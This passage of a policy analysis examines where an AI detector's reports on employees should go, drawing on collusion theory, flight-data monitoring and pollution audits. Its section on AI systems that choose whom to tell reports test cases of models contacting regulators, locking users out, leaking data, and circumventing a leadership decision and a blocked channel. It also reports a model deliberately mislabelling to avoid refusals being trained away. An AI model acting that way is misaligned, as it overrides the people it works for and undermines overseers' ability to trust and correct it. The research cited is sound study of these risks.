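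Lewis Silkin rates a complete ban on AI in grievances as the riskiest option for employers, partly because some disabled employees find the process harder to use without AI.

The company could start by reducing its detector's false alarms, since that doesn't require anyone to complain less. It should also keep detector reports and staff complaints in separate queues. Suppose the 300 extra items are staff complaints and the company has adopted the stricter threshold. In a single queue of 351, reviewers choosing at random would find about 4 of the 15 real detector reports. With separate queues, they could read all 51 detector reports, find all 15 real ones, and still read 49 complaints, or about one in six. Any given genuine complaint would therefore probably go unread that week. The company would need to carry unread complaints over to the following week, and hire another reviewer if the backlog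 kept growing.

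## Sending reports to the individual or the line manager

The company could shrink the reviewers' queue by sending each report to the lead it concerns or to that lead's manager. Two hundred reports a week are too many for a small team of reviewers, but they average only one for each of the company's 200 leads. The choice of recipient also changes how much a report harms the lead, and so whether the lead benefits from gaming the system.

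The table applies the earlier cost formula to three recipients, with effort and the chances of a report unchanged. A lead who is the only reader sees every report, and the penalty is 4, for the embarrassment. A strict manager acts on 80% of reports and imposes a penalty of 20, such as a poor appraisal. A manager who gains from the practice, perhaps through a bonus for releasing on time, acts on only 10%.

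| Option | Only the lead | Strict manager | Manager who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| Shift channel | 2.4 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Perform | 3.8 | 6.2 | 3.4 |
| Flood | 5 | 8 | 4.5 |
| Change conduct | 10 | 10 | 10 |

### When only the lead sees the report

A private report gives the lead almost no reason to game the detector. The lead loses 2 by carrying on and 2.4 by shifting, so they keep discussing defects in company chat. (The figure for flooding is based on the assumption that a flood halves the chance of the lead reading any one report, but nobody has a reason to flood themselves with reports.) The lead also has no reason to log the defects, because they would still lose 10 by doing so.

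Honest change becomes the least burdensome option only if its net burden falls below 2, which requires a lead who already wants to be open. If living up to the value is worth 9 to the lead, the net burden is 1, and the embarrassment is enough to bring about honest change. If the company also stopped counting known defects against a team before release, which cut the burden of logging from 10 to 5 in the earlier example, a wish to be open worth 4 would be enough.

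Some leads will act without the embarrassment. Argyris argued that people can break a value while sincerely believing they follow it. A lead who would gladly log defects, but hasn't noticed that three were only mentioned in chat, just needs to be told. The company can estimate how common such leads are by counting, without names, how often a private report leads to a ticket that a support engineer can understand. If hardly any reports do, most leads probably already knew about the gap.

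Such a lead would benefit even more from a reminder on day four, before there is any gap to report. Electronic work diaries already warn some truck drivers when a rest break is coming up. In *I’m Not Right to Drive, but I Drove out the Gate*, an interview study of fatigue in trucking, 33 participants discussed how diaries and other monitors may help drivers rest and comply. None raised privacy as a concern, though people who accept that tired driving is dangerous may be unusually willing to accept a monitor.

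False reports also do less damage when they go only to the lead, who knows that the supposed defect was a feature request and can ignore the report. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of the defects that nobody held back, an honest lead's expected loss is 0.2. It is 2 if the reports go to reviewers who act on 80% of them, with a penalty of 50.

### Feedback for development and feedback for evaluation

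Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance*, tested whether people object less to monitoring that is meant to help them. They asked 814 people in the United States to imagine selling products by phone while either an algorithm or a person analysed some of their calls, either to evaluate them or to give them developmental feedback. Participants then answered questions about whether they would want to quit, on a scale from 1 to 7. When an algorithm analysed the calls, the average was 5.20 for evaluation and 4.34 for developmental feedback, a difference of about half a standard deviation. When a person did, the averages were 4.92 and 4.55.

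Wanting to quit an imaginary job is very different from gaming a real detector. Another of their studies asked about gaming as one item on a scale of resistance. It found that people wanted to resist algorithms more than human monitors, but it didn't compare different purposes for the monitoring. The participants in the call-centre study also had no history with the employer, so they had little reason to doubt the stated purpose. Amazon's staff doubted the company when it said its AI leaderboard wouldn't affect their reviews.

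Two of the experiments suggest that who delivers the criticism matters too. Groups of students thought up themes for a theme park over Zoom. After three minutes, either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed", really an account the researchers had set up, told each group that it wasn't producing enough ideas. Working alone afterwards, students in the AI condition came up with 6.1 ideas on average, compared with 8.4 in the human condition. A second experiment with more closely matched conditions found a smaller gap, 6.2 against 7.7. A detector that sends blunt private reports could therefore make people worse at their jobs even if nobody games it.

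Kluger and DeNisi found a similar risk in feedback generally in their 1996 meta-analysis. Telling people how they were doing improved performance on average but reduced it in more than a third of cases. The company can't assume that a report helps just because it is private.

There is better evidence from real workplaces that people judge conduct differently when pay depends on it. *Where all the Children are Above Average* (Jawahar and Williams, 1998) combined 22 experiments, with a total sample of 57,775, that compared performance ratings made for decisions such as pay and promotion with ratings made for research, feedback or development. Ratings made for decisions averaged 0.32 standard deviations higher, enough to lift a typical employee to about the 63rd percentile of the other ratings. The difference was 0.41 in field settings and only 0.09 in laboratories.

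The results varied a lot, and a few studies found the opposite. Three studies supplied 92% of the sample, so Jawahar and Williams gave every study equal weight to stop those three from dominating the average. When a report affects pay, the people who check the detector's work have colleagues to protect, even though its language model does not. If the company asks leads or managers whether a report was correct so that it can adjust the threshold, they will probably answer more honestly when nobody's pay depends on their answers.

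### How airlines keep crews' names from management

Airlines have run a system of this kind for decades. Their aircraft record data from routine flights, and software checks it for departures from set limits, such as a descent faster than 1,000 feet a minute on approach. The British aviation regulator's guidance, *GM1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring*, also covers deviations from standard operating procedures. An airline therefore compares what crews do with what it says they should do, much as a value-gap detector would, though a descent rate takes far less interpretation than a chat message.

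*Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes how to protect crews. The airline hides identifying details when it first processes the flight data. Only a gatekeeper, normally a captain from the pilots' association, can link an event to a crew, and only for a limited time. Nobody may contact a pilot about an event unless the gatekeeper agrees. In the FAA's sample plan, the airline also promises never to discipline a pilot based on the data.

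Management still learns a lot from this arrangement. The FAA says that data from many flights have proved more useful than detailed data from one flight for finding the root causes of systemic problems. If every type of aircraft descends too fast at one airport, for example, the approach to that airport may need changing. The airline's response can also depend on severity. It might simply count the flights that bank past 45 degrees, but have the gatekeeper consider contacting the crew of a flight that banks past 60.

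Airlines with such programmes credit them with preventing accidents, but the FAA does not compare these airlines with similar ones that had no programme. The design has lasted, though. The Hong Kong Civil Aviation Department's *Flight Data Monitoring* (2025) still defines the practice as non-punitive and includes a sample confidentiality agreement.

Pilots are also unusually well suited to private reports. They share the risk of a bad landing because they are on board, and they can't avoid having the landing recorded. A team lead may benefit from hiding a defect and can avoid monitoring by discussing it over the phone. Airline experience therefore best supports using private reports for conduct that people themselves want to correct.

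The software company could have its leads elect a gatekeeper from among themselves. In the first example, the detector sent 65 reports a month, 17 of them false. Checking them all at 15 minutes each would take the gatekeeper about 16 hours. The gatekeeper could discard the obvious mistakes and speak to a lead when a report looked serious. Managers would get monthly counts by product. If most of the reports came from products with the same release date, managers would have a reason to consider whether the date was the problem before blaming the leads.

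### Using private reports for discipline later

All of this depends on leads believing that private reports will stay private. Suppose they suspect that a report could later bring a disciplinary penalty of 50, on top of the embarrassment of 4. They do better by shifting than by carrying on once the total expected penalty exceeds 5, which happens when they put the chance of discipline above 2%. A new chief executive, a lawsuit or one colleague's unexplained dismissal could easily create that much suspicion.

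The company would benefit from breaking its promise of privacy, because a year of reports might contain good evidence against several leads, but it could do so only once. Jawahar and Williams considered the same trick of collecting performance ratings for research and then using them for decisions. They called it "a one-time solution at best" and "at worst dishonest".

Managers at airlines in China used flight data to ask crews what had happened on a flight and then punished them, according to Flight Safety Foundation (2009). In 2003 the Chinese regulator called on airlines to start non-punitive programmes. Frank Hankins, a Boeing training captain in China, said that most of the mainland still punished pilots for even minor deviations, and that crews felt pressure to fly by the book because they were watched by the "QAR police", named after the quick access recorder. Neither Hankins nor the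 article's other source appears to have measured how this affected crews' candour, but a pilot who has seen a colleague punished for explaining a mistake has a reason to explain less.

An absolute promise would be hard to keep, so the company should write down exceptions before launch. The FAA's protection from enforcement does not cover deliberate or criminal acts, but the company couldn't just copy that wording. A lead who holds back a defect has usually done so deliberately, unlike a pilot who lands hard, so an exception for deliberate acts would cover nearly every case the detector was built to find. A narrower exception might cover defects that expose customers' data or could injure someone.

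Reports under that exception shouldn't go to the lead first, because a wrongdoer who gets a private report learns that the company has found something. The lead could then delete the early drafts of a repair or agree on a story with the engineer. The company can reduce the risk from deletion by saving copies of the evidence before it sends any report, but it can't stop the lead and the engineer from coordinating their accounts.

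### When the manager gets the report

If the report goes to a strict manager, the lead moves the conversation to the phone. The lead now loses 8 by carrying on and 3.6 by moving to the phone, and still loses 10 by honestly changing. At a penalty of 20, the lead loses less by moving to the phone than by carrying on whenever the manager acts on more than a quarter of reports. If the manager acts on fewer, the lead can keep holding defects back without hiding it.

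The lead has the least to lose by continuing the practice, with a score of 1, when their manager gains from it. The score is lower than when only the lead sees the report, because a manager who shrugs off the report can relieve the lead's embarrassment. The lead may reasonably conclude that the company doesn't mean what it says about bad news.

A manager with nothing to gain may still be too lenient. In Jawahar and Williams's meta-analysis, the effect of a rating's purpose was 0.40 standard deviations when managers rated their staff, but 0.09 when staff rated their superiors. One explanation they discuss is that managers inflate ratings to avoid giving bad news to people they work with. A manager can also avoid giving bad news by dismissing a report as a false alarm.

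### Collusion between managers and staff

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) plainly explains the standard economic theory of this problem, which Tirole published in a journal the following year. The theory involves three parties: a principal who owns the work, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who watches the agent and reports to the principal. The principal can't see how hard the agent works, but the supervisor has some evidence of it.

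If the principal can see every payment between the supervisor and the agent, the problem is easy to solve. The principal pays the supervisor a fixed wage, so the supervisor has no reason to lie, and pays the agent according to the supervisor's report. The principal then does as well as if they had watched the agent themselves, except that they must pay the supervisor's wage.

Now suppose the agent can secretly reward the supervisor. In Tirole's example, a production engineer checks a sample of a worker's pieces for faults and can always understate how many there are. The principal sees only that the pieces have arrived. If the worker's pay falls with every reported fault, the worker will share some of that pay with the engineer in return for a clean report. Whatever contract the principal offers, the two do best by agreeing on the report that earns them the most in total and splitting the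 money. The principal therefore gains nothing by hiring a supervisor.

Tirole points out that workers can reward a foreman without money, by avoiding trouble in the shop and not taking complaints to the foreman's superiors. Tirole also cites the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a Paris accounting agency and the state tobacco monopoly and found that foremen mostly sided with their workers. Crozier's observations come from two French bureaucracies, and Tirole's other examples are mostly casual, so the theory explains how collusion can happen better than it predicts how often it does.

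Tirole's model suggests that heavy penalties also make collusion harder to prevent. If a report would bring the lead a penalty of 20, the lead will do the manager favours worth up to 20 to have it dismissed. With a penalty of 50, the favours could be worth up to 50. To keep the manager honest, the company would have to make honesty worth more to the manager than those favours. Tirole therefore expects organisations to use weaker incentives than they would if collusion were impossible.

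Because the company can keep a copy of every report from a value-gap detector, a manager can't pretend that a report never arrived, but can still pretend that it was wrong. About a quarter of the reports in the first example were wrong, so one dismissal isn't suspicious. But if a manager gets 40 reports in a year and dismisses 36, when only about 10 are likely to be wrong, somebody else should reread a random sample of the 36. The dismissals may be correct, for example because the team uses words that confuse the language model.

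The manager can also avoid learning about a gap. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to a supervisor who accepts a favour in return for not monitoring the agent. A detector keeps monitoring regardless of what the manager has agreed to, but the manager can leave its reports unopened or ask for a product to be excluded because the product's messages are "too technical". The company can check for unopened reports and have someone outside the team approve exclusions.

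Tirole notes that if the principal can observe something else about the quality of the work, rewarding the supervisor for it can restore some of the supervisor's usefulness. The company could judge managers on the share of customer-found defects that their teams had logged before release. A manager who protects a secretive lead would then score worse once customers found the unlogged defects. Tirole's other remedies include using outside checkers and rotating supervisors, since long relationships make it easier to return favours. However, a manager who arrived last month can't tell which reports are false.

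### Retaliation

A manager can also misuse a true report. Tirole mentions in a footnote that a supervisor with the power to fire people can use that power against someone they dislike, or as blackmail. If every lead holds back a few defects, a manager who receives reports on all of them can pursue only the lead who argued about the budget. The company can look for this by comparing how a manager acts on similar reports about different leads.

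The engineer who mentioned the defect is more exposed than the lead. Reports often quote the message that triggered them, so a manager who wanted the defect kept quiet learns who wrote about it. The manager may give that engineer the next bad shift or dull assignment, and others will notice. They may stop mentioning defects in chat, which makes the lead less likely to be reported without any effort from the lead.

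Private reports to the lead carry the same danger, and an elected gatekeeper doesn't remove it. The report should identify only the defect and leave out the quotation and the engineer's name. On a team of four, the lead can probably still work out who spoke up, so the company also needs a way for engineers to say that they have suffered for it, such as the protected surveys described later.

### What a good manager can do

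The best argument for sending reports to managers is that managers can often remove the cause of the gap. The lead can't move the release date or stop known defects from counting against the team, but the manager may be able to postpone the release by two days and disregard early defects at appraisal. If that reduces the burden of logging a defect from 10 to 3, honest change becomes the least burdensome option under a strict manager, because shifting still has a burden of 3.6. If the report were private, the lead would carry on as before, with a burden of 2.

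Even this result depends on the manager knowing the context. The detector wrongly flags honest leads 5% of the time. If the manager punished them for it at the same rate as the others, honest change would cost 3.8 and leads would again do better by shifting. A manager who knows that "the export thing" was a request for a new file format can discard the report. Airlines also need someone who knows the context to confirm that an event was real, even with precise instruments. An aircraft may appear to drift badly off its approach when the crew is making a planned switch to a parallel runway.

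*Preventing Collusion through Discretion* (2011) makes the related argument that giving middle managers more discretion prevents collusion between them and the workers below them, which makes the organisation more productive. Tirole, by contrast, expects organisations to respond to collusion with impersonal rules that leave supervisors little to decide. The software company could sensibly give managers freedom over release dates and workloads, where they can reduce the reason for hiding defects, but less freedom to suppress reports.

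### Choosing between the lead and the manager

The lead is the better recipient when they can close the gap alone, would probably want to, and a few days' delay wouldn't seriously harm anyone. Private reports also suit a new detector, because leads can point out its mistakes before those mistakes affect anyone's appraisal. Private reports work only if the company can credibly promise not to use them for discipline.

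A report should go to the manager when the lead needs a decision that only the manager can make, such as a later release date. The manager mustn't profit from the practice, and the company must be able to protect the engineers and measure the outcome without relying on the manager's word. If the company can't check the manager or protect the engineers, a private report is safer, even though fewer leads will change.

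The company could let leads decide whether to pass a private report on to their manager. A lead who wants more time could show the manager the report as evidence that the release date is the problem, and a lead who only forgot a ticket could open it without telling the manager. This approach would miss leads who don't want to change. And if the lead and the manager share a bonus for releasing on time, neither is a suitable recipient, because both are better off if the report goes no further.

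## Sending reports to compliance or the board

If the lead and the manager would both prefer that a report disappear, the company has to send it to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the release. In most large companies that means compliance, the department that checks whether staff follow the law and internal rules. A compliance officer can read the code repository, interview an engineer without the lead in the room, and keep the engineer's name out of the file. The officer can also notice when four teams give the same excuse in one month, which no single manager could see.

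The independence may matter more than the extra staff. In 2016 China made local environmental enforcement agencies answer to cities instead of the county governments below them. *Curbing Elite Capture or Enhancing Resources?*, which draws on national data and fieldwork in five provinces, argues that this change can reduce air pollution, more likely by weakening local elites' influence than by adding resources.

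But compliance can also start disciplinary proceedings, which gives employees more reason to game the system. At the penalty of 50 in the first worked table, the lead does best by moving the conversation elsewhere. If the company sends every report to compliance, its best investigators will have less and less to read.

### What the board sees

A board meets a few times a year and can't read 200 reports a week, so it usually sees totals by department, compared with the previous quarter. These totals don't identify individual leads, so the head of the department with the highest total now has the most to lose.

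Suppose a department head is responsible for 20 leads and faces a 0.3 chance that this year's totals will lead to a loss of 100, perhaps in the form of a missed promotion. The expected loss is 30. The head can keep talk about defects off the record, for example by moving it to a standing call with no transcript. If this involves a loss of 5 but cuts the chance to 0.05, the total expected loss is 10, which is 20 less than if the head did nothing. Even if some talk still reached the record, the move would be worthwhile as long as it cut the chance by more than five percentage points. The head could instead postpone releases until the teams had dealt with their defects. If that involves a loss of 20 and also cuts the chance to 0.05, the total expected loss is 25, which is better for the head than doing nothing but much worse than using the call.

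The call also changes the leads' choices. Before the call, a lead whose team is spread over three time zones did slightly better by logging a defect (10) than by shifting (11), where lower is better. With a standing call already in the calendar, shifting might come to only 5. The head has made hiding defects the best choice for up to 20 people without ordering anyone to do it.

Organised gaming is vulnerable because 20 people know about it. If each has a 1% chance of telling someone outside the department during the year, the chance that at least one does is 18%. If exposure would add 100 to the head's losses, the call's total rises from 10 to 28, and postponing releases becomes the better choice. If each has a 0.5% chance, the total is about 20 and the call is better again. Protecting leads who speak up could therefore do more good than a more accurate detector. The arithmetic assumes that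 leads decide independently, which is optimistic when all of them benefit from the call.

The FCA's finding about directors at banks suggests that senior people use such channels, but the best evidence on what they do to a monitor comes from pollution control.

### Who pays the person who reports

Factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat must submit an environmental audit every year. Normally, each factory picks and pays its own auditor, who sends the report to the factory and the regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the regulator, that changed this for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. Each of these plants got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a flat fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then made unannounced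 visits to recheck a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the rechecks earned more.

The researchers also rechecked a sample of the other plants without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but the researchers found 59% over it. Auditors had placed 73% of their readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the rechecks fell in that range. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the estimated cost of doing one properly, so some auditors had probably not taken all the readings.

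Auditors working under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the cut came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution where the factory wasn't paying them, so the result doesn't depend on the new system having attracted more honest people. Some false reports continued. Because Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, it's unclear whether the pay, the random assignment or the rechecks had the largest effect.

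Engineers can measure a factory chimney again ten days later with the same equipment, but nobody can repeat last week's office conversation about the export function. Offices also differ from factories in that the company pays its own compliance officers, so a department head can't withhold their pay. The head may still influence compliance's budget, an officer's appraisal or the officer's next job.

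The software company could therefore have the board set compliance's budget, assign officers to departments at random, and pay an outsider to review a fifth of the closed cases. The outsider could tell whether an officer had ignored evidence in a file, but not whether the officer had avoided collecting more.

### Sending readings straight to the top

Another option is to send reports up without passing them through people who can edit them. Chinese cities used to collect their own air pollution readings and submit them to the central government, which judged local officials partly on the results and didn't validate the data. In the few years leading up to 2014, the government connected the monitoring stations to a system that transmitted readings in real time. The instruments for PM10, a measure of airborne particles, stayed the same.

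*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) compared readings just before and just after the switch to automated monitoring at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, which was 35% of the average after the switch, so the old readings had been about a third too low. Satellite measurements showed no such jump. Of the 74 cities with separate estimates, 33 showed statistically significant under-reporting, which tended to be worse in poorer and more polluted cities. The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) adds that the estimated jump was positive in more than 70% of the cities, so a few bad ones don't explain the result.

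A detector that sends its counts directly to the board would likewise stop managers from editing them. But unlike a particle monitor, which measures air, the detector has to interpret text. Staff write all of that text, so they can alter it instead of the counts.

Some Chinese officials did this too. After automation, they sprayed water near sensors, and in Xi'an they stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, according to *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026). In 2016 the central government responded by handing the stations to six private firms. Fisman and colleagues found that cities then began giving other contracts to the firms that ran their stations. The chance that a city had awarded its firm a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. The increase occurred only in cities whose leaders were under 58, young enough to be promoted.

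After a city signed such a contract, its stations recorded cleaner air, but satellite readings didn't change. Officials also took fewer enforcement actions over air pollution against firms within 15 kilometres of a station. Fisman and colleagues estimate that in these cities the contracts undid between 65% and 130% of the improvement from the reform. Like the department head, these city leaders had a promotion at stake and a fairly easy way to influence the record.

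Lin Yang, an academic who discussed the paper at a conference, raised doubts about it in Yang (2026), *Discussion of "Strategic Capture of Monitors"*. The main one is that the satellite data average over areas about 10 kilometres wide. If officials moved polluters a few kilometres away from a station, the air there would be cleaner, but the satellite might show no change. Cities may also have hired the same firm for convenience. Yang adds that the reform was still useful, because officials could previously manipulate the data without giving anything in return and now had to award a contract. Collusion does happen, though. In 2018, authorities in the city of Linfen detained 16 people for tampering with monitors, including environmental officials and contractor staff.

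The equivalent favour at the software company is probably a job. A compliance officer who hopes to run a product team next year has a reason to treat the person who will be hiring leniently. The company could make officers wait two years before joining a department they have investigated.

### Rules that combine recipients

No single recipient suits every report, so a company will probably use several. It might send a lead's first report only to that lead, escalate repeated or serious gaps to compliance, bypass any manager who is implicated, and give the board totals. Staff will learn where each rule stops applying.

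If the first notice is private and has no consequences, a lead can wait for it before logging a defect. Suppose a lead has five working days to log a defect, and then five more after a notice before the report goes any further. Leads will learn that the real limit is ten days and will rely on the detector to remind them. The company can reduce this by recording the ticket as late even if the lead opens it the same afternoon the notice arrives, and by counting that late ticket against the lead if there is another.

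If only repeated reports go to compliance, each lead can collect a few without consequences. For example, if compliance receives only a lead's third report in a calendar quarter, 200 leads could collect two each, or 400 in all, without compliance hearing of them. Leads currently hold back about 180 defects a quarter, so they could double that number. A lead who already has two reports in March can wait until the count resets in April, or pass the next awkward defect to a colleague who has none. The company can prevent the waiting by reducing each report's weight gradually, perhaps by half every 90 days, instead of resetting the count. It can make passing defects to colleagues harder by counting reports for each product as well as for each lead.

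Repeated reports about the same lead are also weaker evidence than they seem. The detector in the first example sends 17 false reports a month, or about one per lead every year. If these are spread evenly, fewer than one honest lead in 400 gets three in a quarter by chance. But a lead whose team writes four times as much about defects has about an 8% chance of getting three. The rule would then send some of the most open teams to compliance, so a person should check all three reports before escalating the case.

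Severity depends largely on the lead's wording. A fault described as an "intermittent export issue" may stay with the manager, while the same fault described as "the export drops customer records" would go to compliance. A lead can also split one serious fault into four minor tickets, much as the Philippine importers split their shipments.

People who game a rule with a numerical limit tend to end up just inside it, like the readings in Gujarat. Compliance could plot how many days leads take to log defects and look for a spike on day five. Duflo and colleagues point out that such a spike can occur without cheating, because a factory might clean up exactly as much as the law requires. A lead might likewise log a defect on day five because the deadline served as a reminder. In Gujarat, only the rechecks showed that auditors had invented the pattern, so compliance would need to check a random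 sample of day-five tickets for vague ones.

If the limit for sending reports to compliance changed at random, leads couldn't aim to stay within it. Alternatively, compliance could review a random one in ten of the reports that would otherwise stay private. Leads would know the odds of a review but not which reports would be chosen. However, these reviews would reduce some of the candour that private reports are meant to protect.

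A bypass rule sends a report past a manager who is part of the problem. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in AI companies, describes one in the whistleblowing policy of the AI company Anthropic, where reports about the officer responsible for the company's safety policy go directly to its president. A rule like this needs a named person at every step, including for reports about the head of compliance or the chief executive.

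Managers will respond by keeping their own names out of writing. A manager who wants a defect held back will tell the lead in person, so the lead's message to the team implicates only the lead. Staff can also exploit the rule by mentioning a manager to reach compliance faster or to damage one they dislike. Compliance should therefore treat a bypass as a decision about who reads the report, not a finding against the manager.

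*Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sets out a formal escalation ladder for machines that report on the organisation that makes or deploys them. A report goes first to internal compliance, then to an independent auditor, then to a regulator. It can skip compliance if the case is urgent, and move up if compliance fails to deal with it. Someone has to check that the machine had legitimate access to the information and that its claim fits the reliable evidence. The system replaces the reporter's identity with a pseudonym and logs every attempt to look it up.

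This design has not been tested. Its weak point is that anyone who wants to skip a step will learn to make a report look "urgent", and the consistency check will stop only careless liars. Slavkovik and colleagues also limit the ladder to wrongdoing by the organisation, and treat a machine's disclosures about its own users as a question of confidentiality. Most of the software company's reports concern individual leads, so they should not go to a regulator.

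### Totals and small groups

Totals identify people if the groups are small enough. If a board sees three reports from a team with one lead, it knows whose they are. The usual solution is to set a minimum group size, such as ten leads, though nobody seems to have published research on the right minimum for a detector's reports.

Department heads can exploit the minimum group size by redrawing their teams. A head with 12 leads can split them into two groups of six, and neither will appear. A head can also merge a group that has many reports with one that has few. Six leads with 12 reports average two each, but merging them with 30 leads who have 6 reports between them lowers the average to half a report.

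Printing the department's total alongside the larger groups' totals would expose the small group again. If the board sees that 36 leads had 18 reports and that a group of 30 of them had 6, it can work out that the other six had 12. Compliance, not the department head, should decide which groups to combine, and should keep the same grouping from year to year.

Department heads can also improve their totals by insisting on openness for products whose chat the detector reads and being relaxed about the rest. He, Wang and Zhang describe the same incentive in China, where water-monitoring stations register pollution only from upstream, so local officials had a reason to crack down on polluters just upstream of a station and neglect the others. The board should therefore see how much of each department the detector covers.

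Even when nobody has gamed the totals, a board can't tell from them what to do. After the first year in Gujarat, the regulator received a summary of how accurate the auditors had been, but Duflo and colleagues note that it didn't contain enough information to penalise specific plants. A summary like that suits a company trying to find bad release dates, but not one where someone is hiding a dangerous fault. The company could let the board ask compliance to open the underlying cases when a total passes a level agreed in advance, though it should expect totals to settle slightly below that level.

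### AI systems that choose whom to tell

Under all these rules, people decide in advance where a report goes. A language model with access to email could send a report to someone they hadn't chosen, and developers have seen models do this in tests.

The system card for Claude Opus 4, a safety document Anthropic released with the model in 2025, describes tests in which the model found evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users. When it had powerful tools and instructions that encouraged initiative, it frequently took drastic steps, such as contacting regulators and journalists or locking users out of systems. Anthropic said this might be right in principle but could misfire if the model had incomplete or misleading information, and advised caution with such instructions. Anthropic said separately that the behaviour had appeared only in tests with broad tool access and special instructions.

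More recent models did this less readily, though their tests were different. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models from several companies, 20 times each, in a fictional AI company that was about to publish a misleading safety result. Models sent confidential information to outsiders in 9 of the 260 runs. No model did so in more than 3 of its 20 runs, and six never did. The researchers looked for situations that would produce failures and tuned them against particular models, so these rates don't rank the models or predict what would happen in a real office.

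The count also leaves out the cases Lynch and colleagues found most troubling, because they had no reliable way to count them automatically. In one test, an agent raised its concern internally, and the leadership considered and rejected it. The agent accepted this at first. Later it tried to contact outsiders, and when the system blocked it, it gave the evidence to a hesitant employee and helped them raise the matter outside the company. So a model can still influence who finds out, even if the company blocks its outgoing email.

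The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) reports that the leader who said no was a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive. Lynch asked who would be accountable when an AI system supplies the evidence and the encouragement. Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, replied in the same article that researchers can set up such scenarios to produce a particular outcome. He added that Anthropic has an incentive to portray AI as dangerous.

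Lynch and colleagues say a model that disagrees with its instructions should take the most cautious action available, such as raising concerns or declining to continue. They take this from *Claude’s Constitution* by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its models. Under this advice, a model should not contact a regulator on its own initiative, but it could report through a channel the company has approved.

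*AIs as Whistleblowers*, a 2026 proposal, argues that AI companies should train the models they already use for other work to report possible misconduct internally, and perhaps to designated outsiders. As models take over more of the research, employees may no longer know enough about it to spot wrongdoing. In one example, a model notices that someone has removed three safety tests. It investigates and finds that two senior engineers approved the change and that better tests have replaced the old ones, so it doesn't file a report.

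The proposal lists several objections to its own idea. Models may lack context and send so many false alarms that reviewers miss the real cases. People could plant fabricated evidence to ruin a colleague. Employees who know that the assistant might report them may stop trusting it, and perhaps one another. To avoid alerting a suspect, a model might also need a private workspace and hidden reasoning, which would make a misbehaving model harder to catch. Reports from models would also add little if the company's ordinary monitoring would have found the misconduct anyway.

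The objection about fabricated evidence is particularly serious for a value-gap detector, because writing an incriminating message in a colleague's name takes less effort than forging an accounting record. Reviewers should check the original message and the account that sent it before acting on a quotation.

A footnote to the proposal quotes Anthropic's advice for a later model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic recommends against deployments that give the model powerful tools and also expose it to what could look like evidence of serious institutional wrongdoing. A value-gap detector is bound to encounter such evidence, but the company running it can control which tools it has. The detector doesn't need tools for sending email, changing anyone's access or messaging employees it selects itself.

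### Keeping the verdict apart from the routing

Another experiment by Lynch and colleagues gives a reason not even to tell the model who will receive its reports. They asked language models to label whether another AI system had followed an instruction that it had refused on ethical grounds. When they told Claude Opus 4.8 that the correct label would help train such refusals away, it gave the wrong label in 74% of cases. When they told it that the wrong label would have that effect, it gave the wrong label in 3%. Models from other companies were much less affected, but the researchers had picked cases that Claude models tend to treat as morally important. Defining the labels more strictly greatly reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

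Nobody appears to have tested whether a detector becomes more lenient when told that a report could get someone fired. These results make it plausible, and human raters certainly become more lenient when pay is at stake. The software company can easily avoid the problem by splitting the job in two. The model judges whether there is a gap, without information about who will read the report or what they might do. An ordinary program then applies the routing rule.

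Letting the model choose would also be hard to defend as fair. *Why Did My Model Do That?* describes a staged case in which the same model sometimes disclosed a problem, sometimes refused the task and sometimes just did the work. Suppose 60 leads each held back one defect, and the detector sent 15% of these otherwise identical cases to compliance and the rest to the lead. Then 9 leads would face an investigation and 51 would get a private notice, and nobody could tell the 9 why. The model's choice might depend on how fluently a team writes. Random checks also treat people differently, but they give everyone the same odds, which the company can state and verify.

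Fixed rules are easier to game than a model with discretion, which would leave staff fewer ways to stay safely just below a limit, but staff would still adapt to it. A department head who thinks the detector might report to a regulator has more than 100 to lose, and so has a reason to spend more than 5 on keeping it away from the department's messages.

Some cases still won't fit the rules, such as a private notice about a defect that turns out to endanger patients at a hospital customer. The detector could mark such a report as needing a different recipient, with a one-sentence reason. A named compliance officer would then decide where to send it, and the company would record both the suggestion and the decision so that the lead could challenge them.

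## How much to tell staff about what is reported

Once the software company has decided who gets which report, it has to decide how much of the arrangement to explain to its team leads. It can tell them any of the following and keep the rest to itself:

- that a detector reads their chat, email, tickets and meeting transcripts
- which stated values it covers, such as raising bad news early
- which behaviour counts, such as leaving a known defect unlogged
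- the threshold, which combines a five-day limit with how confident the model must be
- who receives each report
- what the recipient can do about it

A lead who wants to be open mainly needs to know which behaviour counts. Knowing the model's confidence level would mainly help a lead who wants to hint at a defect just vaguely enough to avoid a report. Knowing the five-day limit helps both, since the open lead can plan around it and the evasive one can wait until day five.

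### The case for withholding detail

*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) analyses when an employer gains by hiding how it weighs different parts of a job. It cites Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 for keeping the content of civil service exams secret so that candidates would have to study everything. It also cites how American law schools responded after U.S. News published the weights behind its rankings. Some schools cut their full-time places to raise their students' median test scores, or created make-work jobs for their own graduates.

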